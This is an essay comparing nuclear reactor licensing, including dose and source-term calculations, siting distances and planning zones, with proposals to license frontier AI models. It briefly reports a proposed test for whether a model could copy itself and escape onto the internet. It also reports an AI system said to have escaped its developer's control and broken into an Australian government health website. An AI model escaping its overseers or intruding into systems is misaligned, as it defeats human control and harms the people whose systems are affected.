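# Consequence Limits in Reactor Licensing and AI Licensing

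## Consequence analysis and the case for licensing AI like reactors

Consequence analysis estimates, before a regulator approves an activity, who would be harmed and how badly if a given accident or misuse occurred. Nuclear regulators have used it for decades to decide where a power reactor may be built and what its operator must be ready to do in an emergency. Since 2023, some company heads, legislators and scholars have proposed that governments license the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models roughly as they license reactors. They mean general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which people can use for almost any task involving text or code. How useful the comparison is depends on whether anyone can quantify the harm from such a model in advance, or at least set an upper bound on it, as engineers do for a reactor.

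A licence is permission that an authority gives in advance for something the law otherwise forbids. It carries conditions, and the authority can withdraw it. Most products don't need one. A kettle, for example, has to meet a standard, and its maker may have to pay if it scalds someone. This arrangement works when injuries are small enough to compensate with money and common enough for makers to learn from. It works badly for an activity whose first serious failure could empty a city, because compensation comes too late and the company may not have the money.

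Reactor licensing puts the burden of proof on the applicant. *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, a policy recommendation from the research group AI Now Institute, describes it as a process in which operators must demonstrate that they will adequately control the plant's risks over its lifetime. A regulator cannot judge what is adequate without some idea of the possible consequences of an accident. Precautions that suffice for a small research reactor would be inadequate for a power station next to a large town. An estimate of the consequences also affects how far away people should live, how much insurance the operator should carry, and whether to build the plant at all.

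### Three questions about risk

The usual way of setting out such an estimate goes back to Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two engineers who worked on reactor risk, and their paper *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They defined risk as the answer to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what follows? Each answer to the first question is a scenario, s, to which the analyst attaches a likelihood, p, and a consequence, x. The risk is the complete set of these triplets:

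R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick kept the whole set because a single number loses too much information. Suppose one kind of accident happens once in a hundred years and kills one person, while another happens once in a million years and kills ten thousand. Multiplying likelihood by consequence gives 0.01 deaths a year for both, yet few governments would treat them alike. An analyst can instead turn the set into a curve by ranking the scenarios by damage and adding up their likelihoods from the worst one downwards. For any level of damage, the curve gives the chance of suffering at least that much.

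No list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick answered this objection by adding an entry for everything the analyst has not thought of and estimating its likelihood from whatever experience there is. This helps with the second question, how likely a scenario is, but not with the third, what its consequences would be. Nobody can work out the consequence of an unimagined event from its description, so the limit on x has to come from some other source of information.

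Physical quantity is one such source. Suppose a waterworks keeps one tonne of chlorine in a steel tank. The chlorine is the hazard, meaning something that can do damage, whether or not it ever does. If a valve cracks and 200 kilograms escape, that is the release. The exposure is the amount that people nearby breathe in, which depends on the wind, their distance from the tank and whether they are indoors. The harm is the resulting injury, perhaps a cough in a healthy adult and something much worse in a neighbour with asthma. An operator can intervene at any of these stages, by storing less chlorine, fitting a second valve, keeping houses at a distance or telling residents to shut their windows. The tank cannot release more than the tonne it holds, even if the engineers have overlooked something about the valves.

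A reactor, like a tank, holds material that can escape, but it is far more complicated. Its inventory is the amount of each radioactive substance in its core or fuel pool. Engineers calculate how much of the inventory would escape, in what form and when, and call the result the source term.

### Radioactivity and dose

Radioactive atoms give off radiation as they decay, and a substance's half-life is the time it takes for half of its atoms to decay. The fraction left after a time t is (1/2)^(t/T), where T is the half-life. Iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland, has a half-life of about eight days, so only about a thousandth remains after eighty days. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about thirty years and can contaminate land for generations.

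Becquerels and curies measure radioactivity. One becquerel is one decay per second. The curie, an older unit still common in American documents, is 37 billion decays per second, roughly the activity of a gram of radium. The harm to a person also depends on the type of radiation, its energy and the organs it reaches. The sievert accounts for these by measuring the energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue, weighted for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs. One sievert equals 100 rem, the older American unit. Several sieverts within a short time can kill. At much lower doses, the main concern is a somewhat higher chance of cancer years later.

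A dose limit is the largest radiation dose that a rule allows a person to receive under stated conditions, such as a year of a plant's normal operation. For decades the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, has set limits of 0.1 rem a year for a member of the public and 5 rem a year for a nuclear worker. Regulators chose these figures as tolerable doses, not as a border between safety and danger, and governments can change them. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* notes that executive orders of 2025 asked the NRC to consult the Departments of Defense and Energy about exposure limits. In licensing, an applicant can calculate the dose at the plant's fence in an assumed accident and check it against a figure the regulator set beforehand.

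### Proposals for a nuclear-style AI regulator

The comparison with reactor licensing reached the US Senate at a hearing on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Senator Lindsey Graham said that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, because the NRC governs construction and issues the licence. He asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether AI tools should need a licence too, and Altman said that OpenAI had been calling for it. Altman himself cited a different nuclear body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as a precedent for worldwide rules. Later that month, OpenAI's leaders asked for "something like an IAEA" to inspect and audit work on superintelligence, according to Watson of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. The two agencies do quite different jobs, but the debate has often confused them.

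Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent auditors would check the results. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line should fall, Altman said that the computing power used in training would be the easiest measure, but that capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents, would be more accurate. These are all properties of the model that bear on what could go wrong, but they don't measure how many people would suffer if it did.

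Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme for so vast a tool, since the same model might write a joke for one person and help another with election fraud. Altman replied that the licence was for more powerful systems to come. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, leaned towards the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a model, with the developer making a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency.

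In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) conceded that OpenAI could not anticipate every abuse or failure of its technology, largely because the systems follow their users' instructions. He added that false information must be distributed before it does significant harm. Compared with the case of the chlorine tank, these admissions are awkward for a prospective licensee because they make much of the path from hazard to harm depend on people the developer has never met.

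Khlaaf (2023), in the October TIME article *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, took the companies' nuclear comparison literally. She argued that nuclear safety engineering assumes small failures compound, which is why regulators examine a plant's fuel, hardware, software and even concrete separately. On that principle, AI regulation should begin with existing systems and their documented harms, such as discrimination and cheaper disinformation. Yet OpenAI was asking for future systems to be licensed while complaining that the European Union's AI Act would over-regulate present ones.

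Despite the title of her piece, Khlaaf opposed a general licensing scheme. She argued that AI systems run on ordinary hardware and software, so a licence for AI as such would cover a great deal of computing and reserve basic tools for a privileged few. A computing-power threshold like the one Altman described would address much of that concern, because few developers train models on that scale. Her other objection is harder to answer. Nuclear risks, she wrote, are "tethered to tractable and compounding risks" that scientists had studied in detail since the Manhattan Project, whereas forecasts of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all kinds of tasks, had no comparable scientific basis. AI has advanced a long way since 2023 and its dangers look less remote than they did, but that does not supply the missing calculation.

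When Altman testified to the Senate again in May 2025, Fortune (2025) found that he had moved far from his earlier call for a licensing agency. The idea returned in September 2026, when Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, called for a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aircraft. The agency would require certification before release, and developers who released a model without it would face criminal penalties. Khanna was responding to the resignation of a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10%. Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that the bill Khanna outlined later that month would have the agency license both the training and the deployment of models.

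The day after Khanna's note, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein published a design for such a body. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) opens with the NRC as a precedent and proposes a commission of perhaps five members that could investigate companies, make rules and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. Sunstein was undecided about licensing. He wrote that the commission might have that power, but added, "This is not clear." He also suggested that its rules should generally weigh costs against benefits. Even without licensing, that would require consequence analysis, because the benefit of a safety rule is the harm it prevents, which someone would have to estimate.

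Other proposals that year borrowed other parts of nuclear practice. According to Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, a former safety lead at OpenAI wanted advanced models to be released with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj recommended that AI companies imitate the nuclear industry's self-regulation, which they could do without waiting for a law.

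*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) borrows most literally from nuclear regulation. It proposes that federal agencies assign AI models to hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities. However, the Energy Department sorts facilities largely by how much radioactive material they contain and how far the effects of an accident could reach. An AI model contains no comparable material to measure, so the levels would need another basis. The plan suggests testing them against real incidents, which is sensible but cannot reveal much about accidents larger than any so far.

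### Weapons control and plant safety

The best-known objections to the nuclear comparison concern the IAEA. Stewart (2023) explains in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that the agency's safeguards give confidence that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. An agency like the NRC has to judge whether a plant will injure the people who live near it. These tasks are separate, since a country could take plutonium for bombs from safe reactors, or have a meltdown with all its nuclear material accounted for.

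In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a June 2023 comment for the London institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued that weapons control works because bombs require special materials, which are hard to make and leave traces that inspectors can detect. AI is general-purpose software, which they thought difficult or impossible to contain. They added that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. By October 2026 Bhardwaj could cite an AI system that had escaped its developer's control and broken into a government health website in Australia, which is evidence of a loss of control but not of a catastrophe.

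*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2024) concedes that advanced AI, like nuclear technology, depends on a scarce physical input, in its case specialised chips, but argues that the differences are larger. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, whereas the same AI model may help one user find a drug and another make a nerve agent. Dozens of companies build notable models, and once a developer has published one, anybody can copy it. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich doubts the first contrast, between reactors and AI models, pointing out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises were disputes over where the line between peaceful and military use lay, and that states settled it by negotiation. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*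 (AI Frontiers, 2025) also argues that nuclear comparisons distract from practical rules for particular sectors.

Much of this does not weaken the comparison with power plants. Whether plutonium leaves traces matters a great deal to a treaty inspector but very little to a domestic agency, because applicants bring the agency their plans. The ease of copying a model does weaken the comparison. A reactor stays where its owner built it, and a regulator that withdraws the licence can have it shut down. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, no regulator can recall the copies. Klyman and Piliero also note that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning, or training it further. An agency that approved publication would be approving whatever strangers later made from the model, and would have to judge that in advance.

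The critics still want someone to make that judgement. Afina and Lewis recommend a system like the FDA's, with staged release and comprehensive assessments of a product's direct and indirect effects. Klyman and Piliero suggest that governments consider requiring rigorous risk assessments in secure facilities before deployment, as with dangerous biological research. Under either arrangement, a developer would have to describe what could go wrong and what would follow, as a reactor applicant does. The reactor applicant can start from a known stock of radioactive material, but it is much less clear what a regulator can assess when the consequence has no physical limit.

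## How the radioactive release from a reactor accident is calculated

To estimate the release from a reactor accident, engineers start with the radioactive material in the core and work out how much gets through each stage on the way out. Damaged fuel releases part of the material. Some of this settles or washes out inside the containment, the sealed steel or concrete building around the reactor, and some leaks into the open air. People downwind then breathe in a little of it.

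The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, published a standard version of this calculation in 1962. *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962), which engineers usually call TID-14844, was meant to help applicants work out how far a reactor had to be from other people. Many of its figures are out of date, but it lists every input, and the order of the steps has hardly changed.

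### The inventory

Most of the dangerous material in a working reactor consists of fission products, the fragments left when uranium atoms split. Producing one megawatt of heat takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ fissions a second, and about 2.9% of those fissions yield iodine-131. After several weeks at full power, iodine-131 decays as fast as it forms, so its stock levels off. At that point the number of decays per second equals the number of new atoms per second. Dividing by 3.7 × 10¹⁰, the number of decays per second in a curie, gives the stock for each megawatt of heat:

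3.2 × 10¹⁶ × 0.029 ÷ (3.7 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 25,100 curies

An engineer can estimate a reactor's stock of iodine-131 quite closely from its power, because this isotope decays fast enough for its decay to balance its production. Caesium-137 decays too slowly to reach this balance while the fuel is in the core, so its stock depends on the fuel's burnup, the total energy produced per tonne of fuel.

McKenna and Glitter (1988), in *Source Term Estimation During Incident Response to Severe Nuclear Power Plant Accidents*, listed 33 radioactive substances that matter to people outside the plant. By their figures, a plant generating 1,000 megawatts of electricity holds about 85 million curies of iodine-131, 170 million of xenon-133 and 4.7 million of caesium-137. Curies alone are a poor measure of danger, partly because xenon, unlike iodine, is an inert gas that the body barely retains. Even so, McKenna and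 Glitter estimated that a sudden release of all the inert gases in a core could give someone a mile away a whole-body dose of about 100 rem.

### From the fuel to the open air

DiNunno and colleagues wrote that engineers could estimate the amount of each substance in a reactor fairly closely, but that the quantity an accident would release was "unpredictable".

Radioactive material must pass several barriers to escape a reactor. Fission products form inside ceramic fuel pellets, which are sealed in metal tubes called cladding. The vessel and pipes of the cooling system surround the fuel, and the containment surrounds them. Operators can stop the chain reaction, but the fission products keep giving off heat as they decay. If cooling fails, this heat can burst the cladding and release the gases that have collected under it. McKenna and Glitter put this stage at roughly 700 to 1,150°C. More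 material leaves the pellets at about 1,650°C, and the fuel melts at about 2,500°C.

The release fraction, the share of an element's inventory that escapes, varies greatly between elements. Melting fuel releases nearly all its xenon and krypton. Iodine and caesium also evaporate readily, while most of the cerium and plutonium stays in the melt. The fraction also depends on the course of the accident. Soffer, Burson and colleagues explained in *Accident Source Terms for Light-Water Nuclear Power Plants* (1995) that when the cooling system is at high pressure, vapour and particles linger in it and many stick to the pipes. At low pressure, steam sweeps them into the containment before they can settle.

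Once inside the containment, particles fall to the floor, stick to walls and dissolve in water. Sprays and filters remove more of them, and in some plants the steam bubbles through a large pool. These processes remove little of the inert gases. DiNunno and colleagues assumed that half the iodine reaching the containment would stick to surfaces, although they thought natural processes might reduce the airborne amount by a factor of three to ten. They did not count the effect of sprays or filters, which they estimated could reduce it by a further factor of 10 to 1,000.

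No containment is perfectly tight. DiNunno and colleagues assumed a leak of 0.1% of the airborne contents a day, with no fall in the rate as the pressure dropped. While the material waits to leak out, it also decays. Their expression for the activity that escapes is:

Q = q × F₁ × F₂ × [L ÷ (L + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(L + λ)t)]

Here q is the inventory, F₁ is the fraction that enters the containment and F₂ is the fraction of this that stays airborne. L is the leak rate, λ is the rate of radioactive decay and t is the time since the leak began, all in matching units.

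The term L ÷ (L + λ) shows how much delay reduces the release. Iodine-131 decays at about 8.6% a day, so with a leak of 0.1% a day, about 1.1% of the airborne iodine-131 escapes, however long the leak continues, and the rest decays inside the building. Delay reduces the release of caesium-137 much less because it decays far more slowly, which is why removing it by settling, sprays and pools matters so much.

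### The dose formula

The dose from breathing in the cloud is the product of four quantities:

D = Q × (χ/Q) × B × K

- D is the dose to the organ in question.
- Q is the activity released during the period of exposure, in curies.
- χ/Q is the dispersion factor, in seconds per cubic metre. It gives the concentration in the air where the person stands, added up over the time the cloud takes to pass, for each curie released.
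- B is the person's breathing rate, in cubic metres per second.
- K is the dose to the organ per curie inhaled.

Multiplying the first three quantities gives the number of curies inhaled, and K converts that number into a dose. K accounts for how much of the substance reaches the organ, how long it stays there, the energy of each decay and the mass of the organ. For iodine-131 and the thyroid, DiNunno and colleagues used a K of 1.48 million rads per curie. The rad is an older unit of absorbed energy, and for the radiation iodine gives off, one rad counts as one rem.

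The dispersion factor takes more work. The usual model treats the cloud as a plume that is densest along its centre line and thins out to the sides and upwards along a bell-shaped curve. For a leak at ground level, the factor on the centre line is:

χ/Q = 1 ÷ (π × u × σy × σz)

The wind speed in metres per second is u, and the standard deviations σy and σz measure the plume's spread sideways and upwards in metres. A faster wind dilutes the leak more because more air passes the building while each curie escapes. The formula also accounts for the ground, which doubles the concentration by stopping the plume from spreading downwards.

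DiNunno and colleagues assumed a wind of 1 metre per second and the stable air of a calm night, which mixes slowly. They expected such weather 15% to 25% of the time in most of the United States. With d as the distance in metres, they set:

σy = 0.40 × d^0.75 ÷ √2 and σz = 0.07 × d^0.75 ÷ √2

At one kilometre, σy is about 50 metres and σz about 9 metres, so the plume is low and narrow. The dispersion factor there is 7.19 × 10⁻⁴ seconds per cubic metre.

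### An example with iodine-131

*Calculations in Support of a Potential Definition of Large Release* (Hanson, Davis and Mubayi, 1994) uses a default size of 3,412 megawatts of heat for a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type. For a reactor of that size, the 1962 assumptions give the following amounts of iodine-131 for a person who stands one kilometre downwind for the first two hours.

| Stage | Assumption | Iodine-131 (curies) |
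|---|---|---|
| In the core | 25,100 curies per megawatt of heat | 85.6 million |
| Released into the containment | 50% of the core's stock | 42.8 million |
| Still airborne | 50% of the amount released | 21.4 million |
| Leaked in two hours | 0.1% a day | 1,774 |
| Inhaled | 10 cubic metres of air in eight hours | 0.00044 |

The breathing rate is that of an adult during the active part of the day, or 3.47 × 10⁻⁴ cubic metres per second. The dose to the thyroid is then:

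D = 1,774 × (7.19 × 10⁻⁴) × (3.47 × 10⁻⁴) × (1.48 × 10⁶) ≈ 655 rad

That dose is more than twice the 300 rem that the AEC used as a reference value for a site's boundary, and other forms of iodine in the same leak would add about 80% to it. Yet the person has inhaled less than 0.0005 curies of the 85.6 million in the core.

Distance and leak rate change the thyroid dose from iodine-131 as follows, with everything else the same.

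| Distance downwind | Leak of 0.01% a day | Leak of 0.1% a day | Leak of 1% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 metres | 185 rad | 1,850 rad | 18,500 rad |
| 1 kilometre | 66 rad | 655 rad | 6,550 rad |
| 5 kilometres | 5.9 rad | 59 rad | 586 rad |
| 10 kilometres | 2.1 rad | 21 rad | 207 rad |

The dose is proportional to the leak rate. It falls faster than the distance grows because the plume spreads both sideways and upwards, so at ten times the distance the dose is about 32 times smaller. If a containment leaked at ten times its design rate, people would have to be about 4.6 times as far away to receive the same dose.

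DiNunno and colleagues knew that they had combined several cautious assumptions. They assumed that the wind blew in one direction, although shifts over several days could reduce the dose by a factor of 2 to 50, and that nothing fell out of the cloud on the way. Better weather than they assumed, which most sites have about three-quarters of the time, could reduce the dose by a factor of 5 to 1,000. They concluded that the real doses would probably be many times lower than the calculated ones.

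This conclusion depended on the containment holding, an assumption that affects the calculated dose more than any other. In two hours, a leak of 0.1% a day releases about one part in 12,000 of the airborne iodine. If the building failed at the start and all the airborne iodine escaped in those two hours, the formula would give a dose about 12,000 times larger. DiNunno and colleagues gave no figure for this case but acknowledged that the consequences would rise by "many orders of magnitude".

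### From an instant release to a timed one

The AEC told applicants to assume that a core meltdown released all the inert gases, half the iodine and 1% of the solid fission products into the containment, without asking them to show how the core would melt. Its successor's guides treated this release as instantaneous. The fractions came largely from late-1950s experiments in which researchers heated small samples of irradiated fuel. The assumed release was a crude description of an accident, but it prevented applicants from avoiding the calculation by arguing that a meltdown was too unlikely to consider.

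In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, far less iodine reached the environment than the licensing calculations would have predicted, which gave engineers a reason to re-examine those calculations. The NRC began a large research programme about two years later. Soffer and colleagues used its results to prepare a new source term, usually known by its report number, NUREG-1465, which replaced the instant release with a sequence of releases over time.

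The timed release begins with coolant, which carries little radioactivity. In calculations for a large pipe break, the first fuel rod fails after 13 to 25 seconds. Over the next half-hour, gas escapes from the gap between the pellets and cladding. The fuel then melts and slumps to the bottom of the reactor vessel. If it breaks through the vessel, it reacts with the concrete underneath and releases more radioactive material, while some of the material that had stuck to the pipes evaporates again. The release fractions for pressurised-water reactors compare with those of 1962 as follows.

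| Substances | TID-14844, all at once | Gap release, 0.5 hours | Melting in the vessel, 1.3 hours | Attack on concrete, 2 hours | Late release from the pipes, 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert gases | 100% | 5% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Iodine group | 50% | 5% | 35% | 25% | 10% |
| Caesium group | 1% | 5% | 25% | 35% | 10% |
| Barium and strontium | 1% | 0 | 2% | 10% | 0 |
| Cerium group | 1% | 0 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0 |

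For design-basis calculations, the NRC uses the sequence only up to the end of melting in the vessel. The calculated release then includes 40% of the iodine, close to the 50% assumed in 1962, and 30% of the caesium, up from 1%.

The bigger change for iodine was in its assumed chemical form. Under the older guidance, designers assumed that 91% of the airborne iodine was elemental vapour and fitted charcoal filters to catch it. Soffer and colleagues concluded that at least 95% of the iodine would enter the containment as caesium iodide, which forms particles that water can wash out of the air. Operators still have to keep the water from turning acidic, or much of the dissolved iodine will turn back into vapour.

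The timing of the release also affects the equipment, because valves must close almost immediately if the release is instant but can take a little longer under the newer sequence. Timing also changes which two hours are the most dangerous. Callan (1998), in *Rulemaking Plan for Implementation of Revised Source Term at Operating Reactors*, noted that the main release would now begin about half an hour into the accident. The first two hours might therefore miss the peak, so the NRC staff proposed using whichever two hours gave the highest dose.

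The NRC considered the 1962 assumptions safe enough for existing plants and let owners choose whether to keep them. Travers (1999), in *Final Amendments to 10 CFR Parts 21, 50, and 54*, presented the rule that allowed owners to adopt an "alternative source term", such as the one in NUREG-1465. The newer assumptions were more realistic, but they put more caesium in the water at the bottom of the containment, so the calculated long-term dose to equipment there could be higher. NRC staff found that the 1962 assumptions were more severe for roughly the first one to four months, but that the newer ones could be more severe after that.

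Soffer and colleagues described the release fractions in NUREG-1465 as "representative or typical, rather than conservative or bounding". They had examined accidents with higher releases as well as lower ones. They also warned that the fractions might not apply to fuel with a burnup above about 40 gigawatt-days per tonne, because such fuel can crumble and escape as powder when the cladding breaks. The NRC's draft guide of July 2026, *Alternative Radiological Source Terms for Evaluating Design-Basis Accidents at Nuclear Power Reactors*, updates the source terms for burnups of up to 80 gigawatt-days per tonne and for more highly enriched uranium.

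### A source term for one design

Both sets of fractions apply to reactors cooled by ordinary water. Soffer and colleagues said theirs should not be used for reactors cooled by gas or liquid metal, whose fuel and coolant behave differently. The American company TerraPower therefore had to develop its own method for Natrium, a reactor cooled by liquid sodium.

For each accident, TerraPower's engineers calculate the damage to the cladding, fuel and core, and then model how fission products move through every barrier to the outside. The resulting estimate of the release is called a mechanistic source term. It is based on best estimates of the physics instead of a release fraction set by the regulator. The design can also rely on a set of barriers that together limit the release, which the NRC calls a functional containment, instead of the single pressure-resistant building that older plants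 have.

The NRC accepts a calculation of the radioactive release on three conditions. Test data must show that the applicant understands how the reactor and fuel behave. The models must cover all the routes by which fission products could escape. The accidents chosen for analysis must bound severe accidents and the uncertainties particular to the design. Wilson's *Submittal of Approved TerraPower, LLC Radiological Source Term Methodology Topical Report* (2025) reproduces these conditions along with the agency's evaluation.

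TerraPower submitted its method for calculating a release in August 2023, but the NRC's staff replied that it lacked the detail they needed to begin a full review. They approved a later version, with limitations, in June 2025. The approval covers the method, and TerraPower still has to supply the results for its plant. The NRC's *TerraPower, LLC* (2025) assesses the company's separate method for calculating the consequences of a release. In March 2026 the NRC granted a construction permit for the first Natrium plant (Nuclear News, *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*, 2026). It was the agency's first approval in more than 40 years of a commercial reactor not cooled by ordinary water.

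A mechanistic source term should describe a particular reactor better than a standard table can, but it also depends more heavily on the list of accidents. In 1962 the AEC assumed a melted core regardless of the cause. A mechanistic calculation produces a release only for an accident that someone has thought to analyse, so the condition about bounding severe accidents is very important. Engineers can test how fuel behaves in a furnace, but they have no comparable test for whether their list of accidents is complete.

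### The physical limit on a release

All these methods rely on three physical facts that make an upper bound possible: a reactor's stock of radioactive material is finite, the material does not multiply after it escapes, and it dilutes and decays as it travels.

The stock of radioactive material is finite, which limits how far an assumed release fraction can underestimate the release. DiNunno and colleagues assumed that about 15% of the core's total radioactivity would enter the containment, so the true amount could be at most about six times larger. They assumed a release of 1% for long-lived solids, which could be too low by a factor of about 100. Calculating these limits doesn't require foreseeing the accident, but it does require a full count of the radioactive material on the site, including used fuel in storage pools and the contents of any neighbouring reactors.

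The second fact needs a small qualification, because a radioactive atom can decay into another radioactive atom. For instance, tellurium-132 has a half-life of 77 hours and decays into iodine-132. Released tellurium keeps producing iodine-132 as it travels, whereas iodine-132 released on its own would be gone within a day or so. But each tellurium atom yields only one iodine atom, and the chain ends in a stable substance. The fission that creates new radioactive atoms needs fuel in a suitable arrangement, which scattered dust does not provide.

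Dilution and decay reduce the dose to each person as the cloud moves away. In the iodine example, someone ten kilometres from the plant receives a thousandth of the dose at 100 metres. But a wider cloud can reach more people. Only decay reduces the total amount of radioactive material, quickly for iodine-131 and very slowly for caesium-137.

This upper bound is far above the figure in a licence application. The core in the example holds about 48,000 times as much iodine-131 as leaks out in two hours. If regulators assumed that all of it would escape, they could approve very few sites. They rely on the containment and the other barriers to keep the release far below the physical limit. McKenna and Glitter warned that doses in licensing analyses "cannot even form an upper bound", because analysts usually assume that the containment stays intact and only one piece of safety equipment fails.

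The harm from a release also depends on the weather and the height of the plume. In *Dose Calculations for Severe LWR Accident Scenarios*, Margulies and Martin calculated doses for a range of releases and weather conditions. They considered their results accurate only to within an order of magnitude, even for a perfectly known release, because winds change direction and real plumes do not travel in straight lines. Rain can wash material out of the plume and raise the radiation from the ground by orders of magnitude where it falls. The NRC placed the Chernobyl release among its most severe categories, but according to McKenna and Glitter, a very high plume made the consequences quite different from those projected for such a release.

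The NRC had a guideline on how often a reactor might have a "large release", but had never put a number on "large". Hanson and colleagues tried to quantify one possible definition, a release big enough to cause, on average, one early death near the plant. They chose a standard site, population and set of weather records, and adjusted the size and timing of simulated releases until the average was one early death. They repeated this for people who evacuated promptly, evacuated late, took shelter or did nothing. They found no single quantity, because each response gave its own set of releases that would kill one person, and these sets changed again when the researchers assumed only ten people per square mile.

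## How dose estimates set reactor sites and emergency planning zones

Regulators use dose estimates to set boundaries around a reactor. The dose formula gives the dose at any distance from the plant, so once a regulator has chosen a dose and an exposure time, an engineer can calculate the distance at which a person would receive that dose in that time. American regulators use two sets of boundaries. Siting distances help determine whether a company may build a reactor on a particular site. Emergency planning zones show where the authorities should prepare to protect people if an accident happens.

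### The siting distances in Part 100

According to the NRC, the AEC issued its siting rule, Part 100 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 100), in April 1962. The rule requires three distances around a reactor, and DiNunno and colleagues published their method for calculating them the same year. *Planning Basis for the Development of State and Local Government Radiological Emergency Response Plans* (Collins, Grimes and Galpin, 1978) gave the dose limits as they stood in the 1970s.

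| Boundary | Assumed exposure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion area | Someone stands on the boundary for the first two hours of the release | 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid |
| Low population zone | Someone stands on the outer boundary for the 30 days the cloud takes to pass | The same doses |
| Population centre distance | None | No dose limit, but at least one and one-third times the distance to the edge of the low population zone |

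The operator must have authority over all activity in the exclusion area, which normally means owning the land. People may live in the low population zone if there is a reasonable chance of evacuating or otherwise protecting them. A population centre is a densely populated place with more than 25,000 residents, a figure that the Federal Register's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2023) repeats.

The first two distances limit the dose to an individual, so they do not depend on how many people live just beyond the boundary. The third partly accounts for population size by keeping towns farther away than the dose calculation alone requires.

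The iodine example shows how the exclusion area gets its size. At one kilometre, the two-hour thyroid dose was 655 rem from iodine-131, or about 1,180 rem with the other forms of iodine. The dose falls in proportion to the distance raised to the power 1.5. It therefore reaches 300 rem at:

1 km × (1,180 ÷ 300)^(1 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 2.5 km

Few power companies would want to own all the land within 2.5 kilometres of a reactor. In 1978 the median exclusion radius of licensed American plants was about 0.8 kilometres. To use that radius, the applicant in this example would have to cut the dose by a factor of about 5.5. Sprays or filters could achieve this by removing a little over 80% of the airborne iodine. Part 100 thus allows an applicant to substitute equipment for distance, as long as the NRC accepts that the equipment will work.

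NRC staff kept the cautious approach of 1962. They assumed that nobody would evacuate and that the weather would be so unfavourable that the dose at that site would be higher no more than 5% of the time. Even so, Collins and colleagues noted that the calculated doses were usually well below the limits. The staff also kept assuming that the containment would stay intact, so the boundary applies only to design-basis accidents.

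### Why the planning zones reach 10 and 50 miles

In 1976 an association of state radiation officials asked the NRC to determine the most severe accident for which local authorities should plan. The NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up a task force chaired by Collins and Grimes. Its 1978 report, NUREG-0396, did not specify such an accident. The options ranged from no planning, on the grounds that a serious release was unlikely, to planning for the worst accident physically possible, however improbable.

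The task force called planning for radiological emergencies "a matter of prudence rather than necessity", and considered four ways of choosing a planning distance. Matching the risk from reactors to the risk from other hazards would have meant deciding how much risk was acceptable, which it thought was outside its job. A cut-off based on probability had a similar drawback. Authorities did not use calculated probabilities to plan for floods or tornadoes, and they tolerated much more likely disasters without any specific plan. A cost-benefit test would have required putting a money value on the injuries a plan prevented, which was very hard to estimate without an actual accident. The task force chose to base the distance on the consequences of a range of accidents, and used probabilities to keep that range reasonable.

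To turn consequences into a distance, the task force needed a dose at which action would be worthwhile. It used the EPA's protective action guides, which at the time were 1 to 5 rem for the whole body and 5 to 25 rem for the thyroid. Officials should consider sheltering or evacuating people they expect to receive more than this without protection. Collins and colleagues stressed that the guides were triggers for action, not acceptable doses. A plan also could not guarantee that everyone's dose would stay below them.

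The task force first looked at design-basis accidents. It took a plant that only just met the siting limits at an exclusion boundary one mile away and calculated the two-hour dose farther out, assuming the wind did not change.

| Distance | Whole-body dose | Thyroid dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mile | 25 rem | 300 rem |
| 2 miles | 8.8 rem | 105 rem |
| 3 miles | 4.8 rem | 57 rem |
| 5 miles | 2.2 rem | 27 rem |
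| 10 miles | 0.8 rem | 9.6 rem |
| 20 miles | 0.28 rem | 3.3 rem |

For this plant, the whole-body dose could exceed the lower guide out to about 8 miles, and the thyroid dose out to about 15 miles. With an exclusion radius of half a mile, both distances would be half as long.

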